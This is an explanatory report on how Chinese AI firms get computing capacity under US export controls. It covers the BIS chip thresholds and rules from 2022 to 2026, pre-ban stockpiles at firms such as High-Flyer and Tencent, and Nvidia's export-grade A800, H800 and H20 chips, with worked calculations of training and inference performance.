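# How Chinese AI firms procure compute under export controls

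## What the export controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls, and for most of that time its stated policy has been to presume that it will refuse an application. Chinese firms have continued to build and run large AI models using chips bought before the rules took effect, weaker chips that the American supplier Nvidia altered for the Chinese market, chips bought under licence, rented machines in other countries, smuggled hardware, and chips of Chinese design. Firms get compute (computing capacity, whether owned or rented) by different routes and in very unequal amounts.

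The controls began in late August 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent letters to Nvidia and AMD limiting their exports, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). On 7 October, BIS issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which covers chips, the computers that contain them, and the machines that make advanced chips. The restrictions on machines limit what Chinese factories can produce in place of the imports. BIS justified the rule by stating that China was using such computing power to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens.

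### What an accelerator does

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models require. Running a language model means multiplying large tables of numbers, called parameters, by other numbers that represent the text. An accelerator does many thousands of these multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. Other accelerators are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, on sale since 2022. The best-known Chinese counterpart is Huawei's Ascend series.

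Training sets a model's parameters. The model predicts the next token (a fragment of text), and software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. By a common rule of thumb, this takes six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would take roughly 500 years to do this, while ten thousand would take under three weeks. This is why developers train on large clusters and why BIS limited arithmetic speed first.

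Inference, which is running the finished model for users, is often limited more by memory than by arithmetic. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion for the same model. An H100 has enough arithmetic capacity to do that some 14,000 times a second. But for each new token, the chip also has to fetch every parameter from memory. That is 70 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte, and the H100's memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second while the arithmetic units sit almost idle. Operators recover much of the lost capacity by serving many users in one batch, so that each fetch serves all of them. Even so, a chip with modest arithmetic capacity and fast memory can be very good for inference. The fast memory used in these chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and place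 right beside the processor.

The interconnect is the set of links that carry data between accelerators working on the same job. In training, the software stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. For the 70-billion-parameter model that is 1.1 terabytes, the whole memory of 14 H100s, not counting intermediate results. The model therefore has to be split across many chips, which exchange partial results throughout the run. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle until those results arrive. Inference on a big model also needs several chips, but seldom thousands.

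### How BIS measures a chip

The October 2022 rule added entry 3A090 to the US control list, which covered chips that met two thresholds. The first was the ability to exchange data with other chips, excluding working memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more in both directions combined. The second was a speed, in trillions of operations a second, that came to 4,800 or more when multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The entry covered a chip only if it met both.

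The formula multiplies speed by bit length because chips run faster on shorter numbers. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The speed used is the theoretical maximum, taken from the highest figure in the maker's manual or brochure. For chips that can skip zeros in a table, only the ordinary "dense" figure counts, and Nvidia's brochures tend to feature a figure twice as high. The limits were just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, the leading chip before the H100, which has a product of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

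The weak point of 3A090 was that it covered only chips with both high arithmetic speed and fast links to other chips. A chip with the full arithmetic speed of an A100 or an H100 but slower links needed no licence under 3A090, and Nvidia soon made such chips for China.

BIS closed that gap a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, dropped the interconnect test and introduced two measures that still govern the trade:

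- Total processing performance (TPP) = peak dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

Total processing performance (TPP) is the product used in the 2022 controls, but defined more clearly, with a multiplication followed by an addition counting as two operations. The applicable die area is roughly the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon.

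Nvidia lists the H100's dense speed as about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The die measures 814 mm², so the performance density is about 19.4.

The new entry has two tiers. The upper one catches any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and also smaller chips of high density. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, set out the thresholds of the lower tier and BIS's reason for it: chips beneath the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. Put together, the tests sort chips like this:

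| TPP | Upper tier (3A090.a) | Lower tier (3A090.b) | Outside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any density | – | – |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | density 5.92 or more | density 1.6 to below 5.92 | density below 1.6 |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | density 5.92 or more | density 3.2 to below 5.92 | density below 3.2 |
| below 1,600 | – | – | any density |

The H100 exceeds both upper limits more than threefold. The test includes density to stop firms from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip, a workaround described in the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. If a designer cut an H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, under the 4,800 line, but its density would still be 19.4 and it would still need a licence. The designer would have to cut the chip into ten to bring each piece below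 1,600, and a cluster of these pieces would need ten times as many chips and far more links between them.

The controls are less strict for the lower tier. Data-centre chips in that tier qualified for a new exception, Notified Advanced Computing, which lets an exporter notify BIS before shipping instead of applying for a full licence, though BIS can still refuse. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs outlined the exception in *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying and Reinforcing the Restrictions* (2023).

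Some of the chips allowed by the right-hand column of the table would be impractical to make. To stay outside both tiers with a TPP just under 4,800, a chip would need about 3,000 mm² of silicon, more than three times the largest die that current machines can print in one piece. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 mm², which is feasible, and Nvidia designed its H20 to stay just under that limit.

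None of these tests measures memory speed, so a chip with slow arithmetic and very fast memory could pass them all and still be good for inference. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) later added HBM itself to the control list, which hurts Chinese chip designers who need to buy it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a limit on memory bandwidth. Since 15 January 2026, the agency has reviewed applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is within both limits. Chips that qualify still need a licence, and the exporter has to meet conditions on supply, testing and security.

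### Whom the rules cover

Nine firms stand out among the Chinese buyers. ByteDance owns the short-video app Douyin and runs Doubao, a popular chatbot. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, operates China's largest cloud business and develops the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, sells cloud services and trains the Hunyuan models. Baidu runs the country's main search engine, makes the Ernie models and has its own line of chips, Kunlun. Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer, designs the Ascend accelerators, which it sells to others and uses in its own cloud.

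The other four are much smaller and depend mainly on their models for business. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer and became famous in January 2025 for its R1 reasoning model. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi assistant. Zhipu, also in Beijing and known abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and builds the GLM models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, makes language and video models and consumer apps.

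Most Nvidia accelerators are made in Taiwan, but US law still applies to them under the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers a chip made abroad if its production relies on certain American technology or software, as practically all advanced chips do. BIS added a version of the rule specifically for advanced computing in 2022.

The controls also cover chips that a Chinese firm designs and orders from a foreign factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on these chips on 16 January 2025 and later corrected it in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under the rule, contract manufacturers must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the upper tier. A manufacturer can overcome the presumption if, for instance, the designer has approved or authorised status. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the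 other ways to overcome it.

The chip controls at first applied by destination. Exports to China needed a licence but exports to Malaysia did not, so a Chinese firm could in principle import H100s into its own data centre outside China. The October 2023 rule widened the list of countries for which a licence is required. It also added the "headquarters rule", which requires a licence to supply any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever it takes delivery. (China here includes Hong Kong, and the rule also covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.) A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance is therefore subject to the same licence requirement as ByteDance in Beijing. Squire Patton Boggs described the aim as preventing such companies from setting up servers in other countries to continue training their models.

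Since January 2026, a Chinese firm's overseas subsidiary has had a harder time getting licences for H200-class chips than the firm has had at home. BIS reviews applications for these chips case by case only when they are exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. It kept the presumption of denial for Chinese firms' premises in third countries. A firm can therefore have a fair chance of a licence for a data centre in Inner Mongolia and almost none for an identical one in Johor. This gives Chinese firms a reason to rent from foreign operators when they want capacity abroad.

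The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have extended licensing requirements worldwide, sorted all countries into tiers, and controlled the parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations rather than to countries or by type of chip. BIS lists organisations it regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to supply them with the items specified in their entry, often everything under US export jurisdiction. BIS listed Huawei in May 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025. Selling to firms like these requires a licence even for chips outside both tiers in the table of TPP and density.

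The list traditionally covered only the companies it named, not their subsidiaries. On 30 September 2025, BIS published a rule extending it to affiliates. *One Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*, by the law firm Lowenstein, describes the rule as covering any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed entities. The rule had been in effect for about six weeks when BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The suspension makes little difference for top accelerators, because the headquarters rule already covers the subsidiaries of Chinese groups. It matters for slower accelerators and other components, which an unlisted subsidiary can still buy when its listed parent cannot.

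### What the rules leave open

Export controls govern exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within a country, so a firm that lawfully bought accelerators before a rule took effect may keep them and train on them for as long as they last. When companies complained in 2022 that the rules had come without warning, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. But the agency tightened its limits in stages, so firms could stockpile chips that were legal under one version and keep them after the next version restricted them.

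Chips below the thresholds are a second opening, which BIS left deliberately because it wanted limits that spared ordinary commerce. The 2023 rule also excludes some chips that are not for data centres, including certain high-end gaming processors, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. How useful these openings are depends on how the thresholds compare with the performance of the most advanced chips. BIS can also close an opening by sending a letter to a single company, without changing the published thresholds, as its August 2022 notices showed.

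The largest gap in the controls was remote use. A Chinese firm that rents time on H100s in a Malaysian data centre imports nothing, because the chips belong to someone else and stay in Malaysia. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legal position to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009, which held that providing cloud computing capacity is not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. The headquarters rule did not change it, because that rule concerns chips that a Chinese company receives.

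That opening has now shrunk. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence when an exporter knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. Divided by the H100's TPP, that is about 760 H100s, enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model above in some eight months. Rentals below that size remain open. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS, in its own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presented the change as bringing remote access into line with the existing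 limits on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses where it used to write "artificial intelligence".)

The same rule extends licence requirements for the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted from these five countries. The rule also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. After less than three weeks, it is hard to judge how well this requirement will work.

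### The rules by date

| Date | Measure | Main effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late August 2022 | Notices to Nvidia and AMD | Limits on exports by the two firms | General rules followed |
| 7 October 2022 | First general rule | Licence for chips at 4,800 and 600 GB/s together | Newer thresholds apply |
| 17 November 2023 | Second general rule | TPP, performance density, headquarters rule | In force, with amendments |
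| December 2024 | Further chip and chipmaking rule | HBM joins the control list | In force, with amendments |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing in tiers | Never enforced; BIS rescinded most of it in November 2026 |
| 16 January 2025 | Due diligence rule | Foundries presume that advanced chips need a licence | In force; stricter since November 2026 |
| 30 September 2025 | Affiliates rule | Entity List extends to firms under 50% or greater ownership | Under suspension to 10 January 2027 |
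| 15 January 2026 | Licence review rule | Case-by-case review for the H200 class | In force |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote access rule | Licence for large-scale rental to Chinese firms; five more countries | In force; 90 days for existing services |

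## Stockpiles bought before the rules took effect

The US rules let a firm keep the accelerators it already owns, so a Chinese company that expects a new restriction has good reason to buy early. If the restriction comes, the company has chips that later buyers cannot get, and if not, it has paid sooner for hardware it would probably have needed anyway.

Chips that Nvidia has not shipped when a rule takes effect need a licence, even if the customer ordered them long before. Large buyers therefore order many months ahead, and some prepay. Tencent made unusually high prepayments in the second and third quarters of 2026, which its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, linked to long-term contracts, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Groups that run a cloud business can also buy chips for paying customers and take the capacity back for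 their own models if supply stops.

The US government has given Chinese buyers less and less time to stockpile before new rules take effect. After the October 2022 rule, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links. Gregory C. Allen, a policy analyst, testified to Congress that officials knew by December 2022 that these sales were undermining the controls, yet the government did not restrict the chips until October 2023, which gave Chinese firms about a year to buy them. The government gave 30 days' notice of the 2023 rule, then shortened that period for Nvidia. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that BIS issued its remote access rule in November 2026, just three days before it took effect.

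### High-Flyer's A100 cluster

The best-documented stockpile predates the controls. In 2021 the hedge fund High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of about 10,000 A100s on which DeepSeek later trained its models. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), written by the company's own engineers, describes the cluster. The engineers chose the chips to suit the popular models of the time, which had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little memory. By their account, the purchase looks like an ordinary investment that the controls later made much more valuable.

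To save money, the engineers used the cheaper plug-in-card version of the A100, put eight in each server, and gave each server one network card instead of the nine in Nvidia's standard server. The chips ran at about 83% of the speed of those in Nvidia's server, but the whole cluster cost about half as much as one built to Nvidia's design. When large language models arrived, the engineers added direct links between pairs of cards, which partly adapted the old stock to the new use.

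### The 2023 orders

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. According to Malay Mail (2023), which carried the story, $1 billion was for about 100,000 A800s to arrive that year, or roughly $10,000 a chip, and $4 billion was for chips to arrive in 2024. The figures come from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

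Data Center Dynamics attributed the buying to fears that the Biden administration would ban the A800 too. Nvidia, however, told Yicai Global that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centres and often order many months in advance (*Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). Both explanations are plausible, since demand for generative AI was rising fast in 2023, and the reports don't show how much the four firms would have bought without the threat of a ban.

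Many of the chips that Chinese firms ordered probably never arrived. Fortune (2023), citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that Nvidia had filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to ship some of the 2024 orders before the new rule took effect in mid-November. But on 24 October Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it the restrictions applied immediately. The Journal put the 2024 orders at more than $5 billion, higher than the Financial Times figure from nearly three months earlier. If both reports are right, the firms received the first $1 billion of chips but never received most of the rest.

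### What Tencent and 01.AI said they had

On Tencent's earnings call in November 2023, its president, Martin Lau, said that the company had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China and had been the first to order the H800. He said it had enough chips for "at least a couple more generations" of its Hunyuan model. Tencent's accounts are consistent with that claim. Operating capital expenditure in the reported quarter was 6.6 billion yuan, more than five times the figure a year earlier, and Tencent attributed the increase to GPUs and servers.

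Lau also said that, to make the stockpile last, Tencent would try to move inference to weaker chips, keep most of the stronger ones for training, and look for domestic training chips. Li (2023) reported that Lau expected the ban to hurt the cloud business because Tencent would have less capacity to resell. These are a company's assurances to its shareholders. Lau did not say how many chips Tencent had, and a "generation" of models has no fixed size.

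"We have stockpiled a lot of Nvidia chips," Kai-Fu Lee, the investor and former Google executive who founded the start-up 01.AI, told Bloomberg in November 2023, as quoted in Fudzilla's *Chinese stockpiling Nvidia and HPC GPUs* (2023). He said the stock would last 18 months, or until about May 2025. *01.AI, a Chinese AI startup, stockpiled Nvidia chips for 18 months* describes a buying spree earlier in 2023 and Lee's view that a model developer should keep raising money for GPUs. *Kai-Fu Lee predicts overhaul of China's AI industry*, by Liang and Howarth, reports that 01.AI was already studying how to use Chinese chips despite this reserve.

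### The H20 rush of early 2025

The next wave of orders was for the H20, which fell just under the 2023 limits. Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, ahead of a possible ban, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* attributes the figure to two people with direct knowledge of the transactions.

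In February, Fortune (2025) cited an analyst estimate that Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for around $12 billion. At that average price, the $16 billion the firms spent on orders in one quarter would buy about 1.3 million chips, more than the estimated total for all of 2024.

Chinese firms bought H20 chips partly because they feared a ban and partly because they needed them to run DeepSeek's models, after its R1 had become famous. Fortune reported that smaller companies in healthcare and education were also buying servers to run the models. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia told investors that it would take a $5.5 billion charge for the lost Chinese sales, Fortune (2025) reported that month. The size of the charge suggests that a large part of the orders had not yet been delivered.

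### What 10,000 A100s can train

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows what a stock of this kind is worth. It is a mixture-of-experts model: it contains many smaller networks and sends each token through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the work comes to:

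6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 A100s would need about 30 days to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s instead. Pre-training, the main stage, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days, and the later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days.

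| Pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 | 10,000 A100s (calculation) | 2,048 H800s (actual run) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip, 16-bit | 312 trillion a second | 989 trillion a second |
| Average speed per chip | 125 trillion a second (assumed) | 343 trillion a second |
| Time | 30 days | 54 days |
| Chip-hours | 7.3 million | 2.7 million |

Each H800 did almost as much work as three A100s, but High-Flyer's older A100 cluster is so much larger that in theory it could finish the same job in little more than half the time.

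In practice the A100s would take longer than 30 days. The chips in a mixture-of-experts run constantly pass tokens to one another, but in Fire-Flyer 2 every eight chips share one network card, and only a few links connect the cluster's two halves. An and colleagues planned a network card for every chip in their next design because they wanted to train mixture-of-experts models on it.

Developing a model also takes far more compute than the final training run. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and said this excluded earlier research and trial runs. A firm that owns its chips can run those experiments at little extra cost, which may be as useful as having the capacity for one big run.

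### How a stockpile loses value

Chips can be reused after training, so a stockpile is adequate until the next model needs more operations than the chips can perform in a reasonable time. Training a model with ten times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3 would take the 10,000 A100s ten months, and a hundred times as many would take more than eight years. An and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's demand for computing power grows tenfold every year. At that rate, even a large stockpile can train leading models for only a year or two, unless developers find ways to train with less computing power.

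Breakdowns seem to matter less than one might expect. An and colleagues logged 12,970 GPU error messages in the Fire-Flyer 2 cluster over a year. About 97% concerned the links between paired cards or faults that usually come from software. Only 57 messages were for uncorrectable failures, which engineers clear by resetting the chip or restarting the server, and only one was for a fault that usually requires returning the chip to its maker. Some memory and calculation errors went undetected and spoiled training runs, so the team tested its servers weekly and saved its work about every five minutes. The cluster was then only two or three years old, and older chips may fail more often.

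Newer number formats further reduce the value of older chips. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which need half as much memory and bandwidth between chips as 16-bit numbers, and an H800 processes them twice as fast. The A100 cannot calculate in that format, so it would have to do the same work with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's latest chips also support 4-bit numbers, and older chips fall further behind as developers design models around the shorter formats.

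Electricity is a smaller expense. Fire-Flyer 2 draws just over 3 megawatts, which at an assumed 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2 million a year, excluding cooling. That is less than half of DeepSeek's estimate of the rental cost of the single V3 training run. Newer chips do more work per watt, which is a reason to replace old ones, but a firm that cannot buy them will keep running the chips it has.

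Inference is the largest new demand on the old stockpiles. Zheng (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值*, reports that revenue from WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI office assistant, grew more than fivefold between the second and third quarters of 2026. Yicai, which published the article, also reported Tencent's figure that WorkBuddy consumes over 100 trillion tokens a day. Processing all those tokens afresh with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take more than twice as many operations each day as the model's entire training, and would require almost 70 clusters like High-Flyer's. The actual amount of computation is surely much lower, because assistants reread the same text many times and operators store the results. Still, a stockpile that is ample for training a model can be far too small to run a popular product.

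### How long the stocks lasted

In May 2025, a month after the H20 restriction, Lau said that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train "for a few more generations", according to Nikkei Asia's *Tencent says chip stockpile can power AI training for “generations”*. The stockpile's expected life was apparently no shorter than in 2023, despite 18 months of use. Part of the explanation is that Tencent had found it could get very good results with smaller training clusters (Sun, 2025). Lau added that inference needs kept growing and that AI agents would increase them further. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Tencent was using its stockpiled chips in businesses that already earned money, such as advertising and games.

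The assurances then became narrower. In August 2025, Lau said that Tencent had enough chips for training and for upgrading its "existing models" (Li, 2025, *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*). By November, he said the supply was sufficient only for internal use. In remarks carried by the Chinese portal NetEase, he said that cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage and that Tencent served its own needs before renting chips out. Tencent's capital expenditure in 2025 was about 79 billion yuan, less than planned, because it could not get enough advanced chips, according to Reuters' *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (2026). In May 2026, Tencent Cloud was still reserving GPUs for internal use, and Mitchell expected relief from domestic chips in the second half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21%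 as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*.

Tencent then resumed buying on a large scale. Tencent (2026) reported in its results for the second quarter of 2026 that it had "substantially stepped up" its "procurement of compute". The Next Web reported in *Tencent’s AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow* that the spending had outgrown the company's cash flow. Mitchell told analysts that Tencent could immediately earn a decent return by renting out all its capacity, but preferred to build its own models, according to the same article. Capital expenditure in the third quarter alone reached 81.4 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025.

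The November 2026 rule on remote access threatens Chinese firms' expansion abroad. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported Alibaba's warning that the rule could affect some of its planned data centres. Lau told analysts that month that Chinese firms had less access to advanced compute overseas, whether they rented or built it. He expected domestic chips to handle inference, but said that training would suffer and that Tencent's next model might take longer to release.

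## Nvidia chips built to fall below the limits

Between late 2022 and April 2025, Chinese firms legally bought an estimated 1.7 million export-grade chips, which Nvidia had altered to fall below the US limits then in force. The weaknesses of these chips changed with the rules. The A800 and H800 calculate about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchange data with other chips more slowly. The H20 calculates far more slowly than an H100, but it has faster memory and exchanges data with other chips at full speed.

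### Slower links: the A800 and H800

Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia had been expecting $400 million in quarterly sales from China when the first restrictions arrived in August 2022. The October 2022 rule exempted chips whose links to other chips ran below 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could slow the links on its chips without reducing their computing speed.

Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the speed of the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Nvidia said the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, meaning buyers could not restore the lost speed with software.

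The H800 followed in March 2023. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China* put the speed of its links at around 300 gigabytes a second and listed Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives a higher figure of 400, cut from 900. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for physical simulations but very little for AI. The H800 matches the H100's speed on the shorter numbers that AI models use.

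Slow links matter most when developers split each multiplication across several chips, a method called tensor parallelism, because the chips then have to combine their results in every layer of the model. DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the engineers divided the layers into 16 consecutive stages, spread the model's expert networks over 64 chips in eight servers, and wrote their own software for moving data between servers. They also arranged the work so that chips could calculate on one batch while sending the results of another. This took skilled engineering, and it is unclear how much the slower links still lengthened training, but the delay was short enough for a small company to train a leading model on these chips.

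The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, so slower links no longer kept a chip below the limits. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) listed the A800 and the H800 among the chips the rule covered.

### Slower arithmetic: the H20

Within weeks, Nvidia had samples of three replacement chips, the H20, L20 and L2, according to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 9 November 2023).

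The H20 performs 148 trillion dense operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, a paper by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. If the H20 uses the H100's 814 mm² die, its position under the 2023 rule is:

- TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368, against a limit of 2,400
- Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9, against a limit of 3.2

The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is only 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. If it had reached 2,400, it would have needed BIS's approval, because chips at that level are exempt only if their performance density is below 1.6.

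Nvidia reached these numbers by disabling much of a large chip. The H20 has 78 working processor blocks, according to *Exploiting What NVIDIA Profilers Hide* (2026), and the H100 has 132, according to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026). The H20 therefore has 59% of the H100's blocks but only 15% of its speed, so each block must do about a quarter of the work of an H100 block. The disabled silicon still counts as die area, which helps the H20 pass the density test. A chip with the same performance would have failed if its die were smaller than 740 mm².

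The 2023 thresholds ignored memory and links, and Nvidia was generous with both. Yihua Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, sets the H20's specifications beside those of the H100 and H800. The table adds the H200, with memory figures from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026):

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense speed, 16-bit (trillion operations a second) | 989 | 989 | 148 | 989 |
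| Dense speed, 8-bit (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,368 | 15,800 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |

The H200 is not an export-grade chip. According to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), it has the same logic die as the H100 but six stacks of newer memory instead of five of older memory. Its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, and Nvidia sold it to China in 2026 only under licence.

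The other two chips in the range, the L20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, are less capable. The L20 uses a graphics processor design with 48 gigabytes of ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, according to Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations*. The RTX Pro 6000D, also called the B40, belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs*.

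### Why the H20 is good at generating text

Take again a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, and a user who sends it a prompt of 4,000 tokens.

The chip can process the whole prompt at once, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory for all 4,000 tokens, and its arithmetic speed limits how quickly it finishes. At two operations per parameter per token, the prompt requires 560 trillion operations, which take an H20 at least 1.9 seconds and an H100 about 0.3.

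The speed of writing the answer then depends on memory bandwidth, since the chip reads all 70 gigabytes for every token. Each read takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 20.9 on the H100, so the H20 is 19% faster at this stage and catches up with the H100 after about 470 tokens. The H20's advantage is greater with reasoning models, which often write thousands of tokens before they answer.

The H20's larger memory also helps when the chip serves several users at once. A chip stores intermediate results for every token of every open conversation. For Qwen-2.5 72B, which is about the size of the model in the example, Zhao and colleagues put these at 328 kilobytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a 4,000-token conversation. After loading the example's model, an H20 has 26 gigabytes left and an H100 has 10.

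| 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, one chip | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a 4,000-token prompt | 1.9 s | 0.3 s |
| Generating one token for one user | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
| 4,000-token conversations that fit in memory | 19 | 7 |

Operators usually spread a model over several chips, which narrows the difference in the last row because the parameters then take up a smaller share of their total memory. With enough users in a batch, the H20's arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck. Liu calculates that an H20 can perform about 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, compared with about 590 for an H100. Generation takes two operations per parameter for each user, so in this example the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300.

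Large mixture-of-experts models leave more of the H20's arithmetic capacity unused. For a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 on 16 H20s with 64 users, Liu finds that generation needs only about 11 operations per byte. Even with the memory running at 80% of its maximum, the arithmetic units would be 12% busy. These figures are calculated from specifications, but tests on an H20 cluster reached 81% of the listed memory bandwidth and 89% of the listed 8-bit speed.

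Patel and colleagues reported that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference, a figure that opponents of the sales have often repeated. The example above shows almost the same advantage, but only for generation. On a job with long prompts and short answers, such as sorting documents, the H100 would be several times faster. Firms that own both H800s and H20s can avoid this slowdown by processing prompts on the H800s and generating text on the H20s. DeepSeek already runs the two stages on separate groups of chips.

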